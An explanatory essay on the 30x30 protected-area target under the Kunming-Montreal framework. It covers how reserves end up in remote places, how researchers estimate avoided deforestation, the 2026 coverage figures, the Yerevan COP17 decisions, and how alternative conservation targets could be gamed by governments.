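Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework succeeded Aichi Target 11. Both set percentages of land and sea to protect, with conditions on which places to choose and how to manage them.

| | Aichi Target 11 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2020 | 2030 |
| Land and inland waters | At least 17% | At least 30% |
| Sea | At least 10% | At least 30% |
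| Location | Especially areas important for biodiversity and ecosystem services | The same, with ecosystem functions added |
| Representativeness | "Ecologically representative" | "Ecologically representative" |
| Connectivity | Well connected, and integrated into the wider landscape and seascape | The same |
| Effectiveness | Effectively managed | "Effectively conserved and managed" |
| Equity | Equitably managed | Equitably governed, with respect for the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities |

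The target sets numerical requirements only for area. A country that is 30% mountain could meet the 30% requirement for land by protecting all its mountains and none of its lowlands. Its protected network would clearly be unrepresentative, but the target sets no number for measuring the shortfall.

Target 3 is to effectively conserve 30% of land and sea. Read literally, this means that a reserve where trawlers still drag nets across the seabed should not count towards the 30%. In practice, coverage statistics include such reserves, and there is little information with which to exclude them. According to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026), fewer than 7% of protected and conserved areas have reported an assessment of how effectively they are managed.

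In a decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2012), governments called for major efforts to achieve every element of the Aichi target, including representative and well-managed networks of protected areas.

The newer framework's Target 4 also calls for urgent action to halt human-caused extinctions of known threatened species. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *2030 Targets (with Guidance Notes)* describes all 23 targets as "action-oriented" and the goals for 2050 as "outcome-oriented". The amount of protected area is therefore a proxy by design, since governments adopted it as a step towards outcomes they defined separately.

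### Where governments put reserves

*High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) compared protected areas with other land in 147 countries. Most national networks were biased towards higher elevations, steeper slopes and places far from roads and cities. The bias was strongest in the most strictly protected reserves. Farmers and developers were unlikely to clear such land anyway, so even perfect enforcement there could prevent little loss.

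In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations of biodiversity conventions* (2018), Venter, Magrach and colleagues compared reserves created before 2004 with those created over the following decade. Neither group was concentrated where threatened vertebrates live, and both tended to avoid good farmland. The newer reserves added 85 threatened species to the network. By choosing different sites, governments could have added 3,086 for the same total area, or 2,553 for the same cost.

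These studies show that governments tend to protect land that few people want, but they don't show that percentage targets are the cause. All the reserves in the 2009 study were created before the Aichi target, and farmers and loggers object to losing valuable land whether or not the government has a target to meet. A target could still strengthen the bias by giving governments credit for protecting remote land that they would otherwise have ignored.

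Researchers could test whether area targets influence where countries protect land by following countries as a deadline approaches. If targets have this effect, countries just short of their target should shift to cheaper land, while countries that have already met theirs should not. The comparison would need to account for differences in wealth and geography.

Residual reserves are common at sea too. Devillers, Pressey and colleagues (2015) found in *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* that the growth of large, remote reserves had produced a similar bias in the global network. The national marine reserves that Australia announced in 2012 made almost no difference to most commercial uses of the ocean.

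The 2004 rezoning of Australia's Great Barrier Reef had better results. Planners had to protect a minimum percentage of each of many small bioregions, so they could not meet the requirement with a few large areas of unwanted water. Some bias may have remained within bioregions, where planners could still close the parts unsuitable for trawling. The nine-site example had the same limitation, because a coarse habitat map let the planner avoid most of the expensive sites.

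However, governments do not simply protect the most remote water available. Only 1.5% of the high seas, which lie outside every country's waters, is protected, according to Campaign for Nature. A program designed to add protected area at low cost might start there, but no country can close the high seas to others on its own. A treaty that entered into force in January 2026 gives governments a way to protect these waters together.

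### How much loss reserves prevent

Forest on a remote mountain often survives without protection, so comparing a reserve there with unprotected forest beside a road would overstate the effect of protection. Researchers reduce this problem by matching, which compares protected land with unprotected land that is similar in features such as slope, elevation and distance from roads.

Suppose a country has 1,000 protected forest plots and 1,000 unprotected ones. Over ten years, people clear some of each:

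| | Protected plots | Cleared | Unprotected plots | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 900 | 36 (4%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Near roads | 100 | 20 (20%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 1,000 | 330 (33%) |

Without protection, the 900 remote plots would probably have been cleared at the 5% rate of other remote plots, and the 100 near roads at the 40% rate of other plots near roads, for a total of 45 + 40 = 85 plots. Protection therefore saved 85 − 56 = 29 plots, about a tenth of the estimate from comparing the totals, which is 330 − 56 = 274. Twenty of the 29 were near roads, although only a tenth of the protected land was there.

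Studies of real protected areas also find that location accounts for much of their apparent benefit. In *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation* (2008), Andam, Ferraro and colleagues estimated that about 10% of Costa Rica's protected forest would have been cleared without protection. Methods that ignored location overestimated the benefit by more than 65%.

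Joppa and Pfaff applied matching to 147 countries in *Global protected area impacts* (2011). Protection reduced the loss of natural land cover in 75% of the countries, but in about 80%, controlling for location at least halved the estimated benefit. In *A forest loss report card for the world's protected areas* (2021), Wolf, Levi and colleagues estimated that protection reduced deforestation rates by 41%. Reserves therefore prevent forest loss on average, but by less than a simple comparison of protected and unprotected land suggests.

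The percentage of reserves that lose habitat doesn't show how much loss protection prevented. Campaign for Nature cites an assessment of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, which found that 73% lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. They lost about 1.14 million square kilometres in total, but could have lost far more without protection. Reserves with stricter protection lost less habitat than others, though part of that difference may come from location, since they also tend to be on more remote land.

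Matching can only account for features that researchers have measured, and a satellite image of intact forest does not show whether hunters have killed the animals. Matching can also overstate how much loss a reserve prevented if loggers leave the reserve and clear the unprotected plots that researchers use for comparison.

A ten-year study can also miss the long-term value of remote reserves. Suppose a new road later reaches the 900 remote plots in the example, and clearing rises to the rates seen near other roads. Over the next ten years, protection would save 20% of those plots, or 180, compared with 9 before the road arrived.

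### Coverage in 2026

Estimates of how much land governments protect differ. UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan*, summarising a Mongabay report, gives an official figure of 18.7% for land and inland waters in October 2026, while Campaign for Nature gives about 20%.

A much higher estimate comes from O'Neill, Beeken and colleagues, who published *Global conservation area coverage substantially exceeds current estimates* in *Nature* on 14 October 2026. They combined global records with national data on places that the global database omits. Veja's *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras* breaks down their estimate, which uses data for 2022:

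| Type of area | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|
| Protected areas in the global database | 15.79% |
| Protected areas that countries recognise but the database omits | 3.64% |
| Other places that might qualify as conserved | 7.38% |
| Total | 26.81% |

The last group consists of potential "other effective area-based conservation measures", or OECMs. These are places, such as sacred forests or water catchments, where the way people manage the land conserves nature over the long term, even if conservation is not the main purpose. Governments would have to assess each one before counting it, and the people who manage it would have to consent.

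According to Correio do Estado's *O mundo pode estar mais perto do que imaginávamos*, the researchers used a sample covering a tenth of the world's land, in all or part of 25 countries and territories, rather than mapping all of it. The sample was designed in an earlier study to represent 89 environmental and geographical characteristics. The researchers collected 65 national and regional datasets, had researchers in each country check how sites were classified, and extrapolated the results.

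To test their sampling method, the researchers used it to estimate the area already in the global database. Their estimate was 16.15%, close to the true figure of 15.79%. This supports the method, but does not show that the additional places are well managed or that all of them would qualify as OECMs.

News reports compare the 26.8% with an official figure of 18.5%. The difference is not an exact measure of overlooked land, because the official figure is more recent than the study's 2022 data. Governments may since have registered some of the places that the study counted as missing, so adding newly reported reserves to the 26.8% could count those places twice.

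The additional land did little to make the network more representative. Of the roughly 173 ecoregions in the sample, 51 still had less than 10% of their land in any of the three groups. Anthropocene Magazine reports that polar and alpine land is heavily overrepresented, while deserts, grasslands, woodlands and temperate forests all fall below 30%. In FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation*, co-author Clinton Jenkins said that adding land does little to prevent extinctions if the species at risk don't live there.

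According to Campaign for Nature, only 14% of threatened species have enough of their habitat under protection. Venter, Fuller and colleagues found a similar share, about 15%, in 2014. The two figures may be based on different species and definitions, so their similarity does not prove that twelve years of expanding protected areas failed to help threatened species. Applying the 2014 method to the present network would show how much has changed.

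Official coverage at sea rose from 8.6% in 2024 to 10.01% in April 2026, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). The increase was about 0.7 percentage points per year. Reaching 30% by the end of 2030 would require more than 4 points per year, about six times the recent rate.

Much of the protected ocean has weak protection. Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* judges only 3.5% of the global ocean to be effectively protected. Infobae cites mangroves as an extreme example from the same report, with 33% in protected areas but only 0.3% effectively protected. O'Donnell and Pike note in *30×30 is within reach* that bottom trawling and industrial fishing continue in many areas that count towards the target.

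Down To Earth's *Nearly 10% of global ocean now protected, 2% increase since 2024* reports that only 1.3% of the ocean is in protected areas whose management effectiveness has been assessed and reported. Some of those areas may be poorly run and some unassessed ones well run, so this figure does not measure the quality of protection. The 3.5% is a judgement of that quality, made by organisations that campaign for stronger protection. Their standard could reasonably be disputed, but it would have to be much more lenient to close the 6.5-point gap between the 3.5% and the nearly 10% reported as protected.

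### What governments decided in Yerevan

The convention's seventeenth conference, COP17, which ended in Yerevan on 31 October 2026, included the first global review of the 2022 framework. According to Down To Earth's *CBD COP17*, a United Nations report prepared for the review found the world on course to meet only one of the 23 targets by 2030, Target 8 on climate change. Estimates of the land coverage that existing national pledges would achieve range from about 23%, reported by Dialogue Earth, to 27%. The pledges would bring coverage of the sea to only about 12%.

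Governments responded with the Yerevan Pathway, a set of priorities for meeting the existing targets. These include reducing harmful subsidies, raising more money and improving monitoring. According to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*, progress will be judged by policy changes, resources delivered, and measurable improvements for nature and people.

This gives outcomes a larger role, but the conference left accountability for results partly open, according to Karen Oliveira, a member of the Brazilian delegation who works for The Nature Conservancy Brasil (Meia Hora, *Brasil contribui para avanços das ações de proteção da biodiversidade*, 2026).

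Governments also adopted a decision on protected areas. The draft they took to Yerevan, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Scientific and technical needs to support the implementation* (2026), proposed better guidance on measuring biodiversity outcomes, including trends in species' populations. It proposed separate indicators for different ecosystems and levels of protection, which would make it harder to hide poor coverage of grassland behind good coverage of mountains. But in that draft, governments had not yet agreed whether to call ecological representativeness a "critical" requirement.

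### The case for counting area

Area has practical advantages over other measures. A minister can understand the target from one sentence, and anyone with a map can check whether a boundary exists. More than 50 countries and territories now protect at least 30% of their land and inland waters, so campaigners elsewhere can ask why their own government doesn't do the same.

Governments added about 5 million square kilometres of ocean to the network of protected areas in two years, and have added more than 1 million square kilometres of land since 2022. It is unclear how much of this they would have protected without a target. A numerical target is not enough on its own, because governments have made little progress on the same framework's target of cutting harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion per year.

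Large areas are also necessary. In the 2014 study by Venter, Fuller and colleagues, the plan that adequately covered every threatened species required about 22% of land outside Antarctica. That plan also had to meet each country's area target, so covering the species alone might take somewhat less. Even so, a very small network would not have been enough, however carefully planners chose the sites. Wide-ranging animals such as wolves and jaguars need large areas in any location.

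A reserve on cheap, remote land may also prevent little loss today but much more in thirty years, as the example of the new road shows. Buying early may be the only affordable way to keep a large forest intact. The case for doing so is strongest where roads and farms are approaching, and weakest for ice and bare rock that nobody is likely to develop.

Defenders of area targets can also argue that governments can improve a weak reserve after creating it. Infobae reports that Samoa has increased the effectively protected share of its waters to 25.6% and Portugal to 9.5%, and that Indonesia has promised to assess how effective 19.1 million hectares of existing marine reserves are.

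The world spends about $24 billion per year on protected and conserved areas, but meeting the target would cost an estimated $100–180 billion. Expanding the network without raising spending would cause the resource dilution that Barnes and colleagues describe, but the expansion would still count as progress towards an area target.

### Alternative targets and how governments could game them

The smallest change would be to keep the percentage but count only effective reserves. At sea, this would reduce the present score from 10% to 3.5%, and governments could raise it by improving existing reserves as well as creating new ones. But a government that chose which reserves to inspect could begin with its best, or write management plans to satisfy a checklist and never hire the staff. Independent inspectors could prevent some of this by visiting reserves chosen at random.

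Governments could also measure how far conservation areas cover species' ranges. *The Species Protection Index* describes an indicator in the framework that does this. Analysts can trace a low score to the species and places that lack protection. Protecting empty rock would not raise a government's score, but drawing a reserve boundary around a threatened frog's forest could, even if logging continued inside it. CAPTAIN's range targets have the same weakness, because they also treat presence inside a reserve as success.

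A target for avoided loss would credit governments with the difference between the clearing expected without protection and the clearing that took place. In the matching example, 85 plots were expected to be cleared and 56 were, so the government would earn credit for 29 plots. Protecting remote land would earn little credit, much less than protecting land under pressure.

Nobody can observe the expected loss, however, and a government that calculates it has a reason to exaggerate. If it predicted that people would clear 12% of the protected plots instead of 8.5%, the expected loss would be 120 and its credit would rise from 29 to 64, even though it had saved no additional forest. A government could also announce a road through a forest, use the road to justify a high prediction, then cancel the plan and claim credit.

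Carbon markets already have this problem. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues studied 26 forest projects that sold carbon credits for avoided deforestation. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Independent analysts could limit exaggeration by using matched land outside the reserves to estimate the expected loss, provided that clearing displaced from the reserves did not distort the estimate.

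A target based on avoided loss would also give governments too little reason to protect intact land early. Protecting the 900 remote plots would earn almost no credit until the road was about to reach them, by which time buying them might cost far more. A longer forecast would correct this, but predictions thirty years ahead are even easier to dispute.

Targets for species' populations and extinction risk would be closest to the goal. Governments would get credit for removing invasive goats or stopping poachers, neither of which changes the area of a reserve. But results can take decades, and drought or disease could undo good work. The choice of species also matters, and an average can hide a decline. If deer double in number and a rare orchid declines by half, the average change is a 25% increase. Governments could avoid these problems by agreeing on the list of species in advance and reporting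 any decline separately for each species.

None of these measures is clearly safe on its own. Planners for the Great Barrier Reef kept percentage targets but applied them to small bioregions, which is a practical model for combining measures. Governments could do the same on land and have independent researchers estimate avoided loss every few years. A government that protected only mountains would then miss its bioregion targets, and one that created reserves without enforcing them would show little avoided loss.

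### How closely governments resemble the simulated planner

Area targets give governments the same incentive that CAPTAIN's area policy had, and governments have often chosen the same kind of land. But governments do much less to maximise coverage than a trained policy would. In 2022, protected areas covering 3.64% of the world's land were missing from the global database. Registering them would have raised official coverage without any new reserves, and a program trained to maximise coverage would have learned to register them all.

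Governments have only a weak incentive to meet area targets. The framework lets them take national circumstances into account, and the convention does not fine countries that miss a target. Ministers also have other reasons for creating reserves, such as tourism, scenery, public pressure and concern for wildlife. Weak incentives leave area targets unmet, but they also limit the damage, because a proxy tends to do most harm when someone optimises it hard. Pressure to meet the targets could grow as 2030 approaches.

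Governments can also change the scoring, which the simulated planner could not do. CAPTAIN had to protect another cell to increase its reward. Governments supply the data on their own reserves and negotiate with one another over what counts towards the target.

Indigenous territories currently count towards area targets generally only if they have the status of a protected area or an "other effective area-based conservation measure" (OECM). Supporters of a change want communities to be able to nominate parts of their land, provided there is evidence that nature is being conserved there. UA.News reports a modelling study in which prioritising Indigenous territories raised coverage to about 36% and greatly reduced the amount of farmland affected. Recognition could also strengthen communities' rights and help them keep out loggers. But if a forest was already secure, counting it would raise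 the percentage without protecting anything more.

People can also object to how a government pursues the target. In Liberia, the forestry authority and the Wild Chimpanzee Foundation want to create Kwa National Park, which would cover 172,000 hectares and protect chimpanzees, forest elephants and pygmy hippos. The Forest Peoples Programme and SESDev want the process postponed until nearby communities have had a chance to formalise their land rights. The park would count towards the 30% figure only once Liberia creates it, but the same target also requires respect for those communities' rights, which is a reason to wait.
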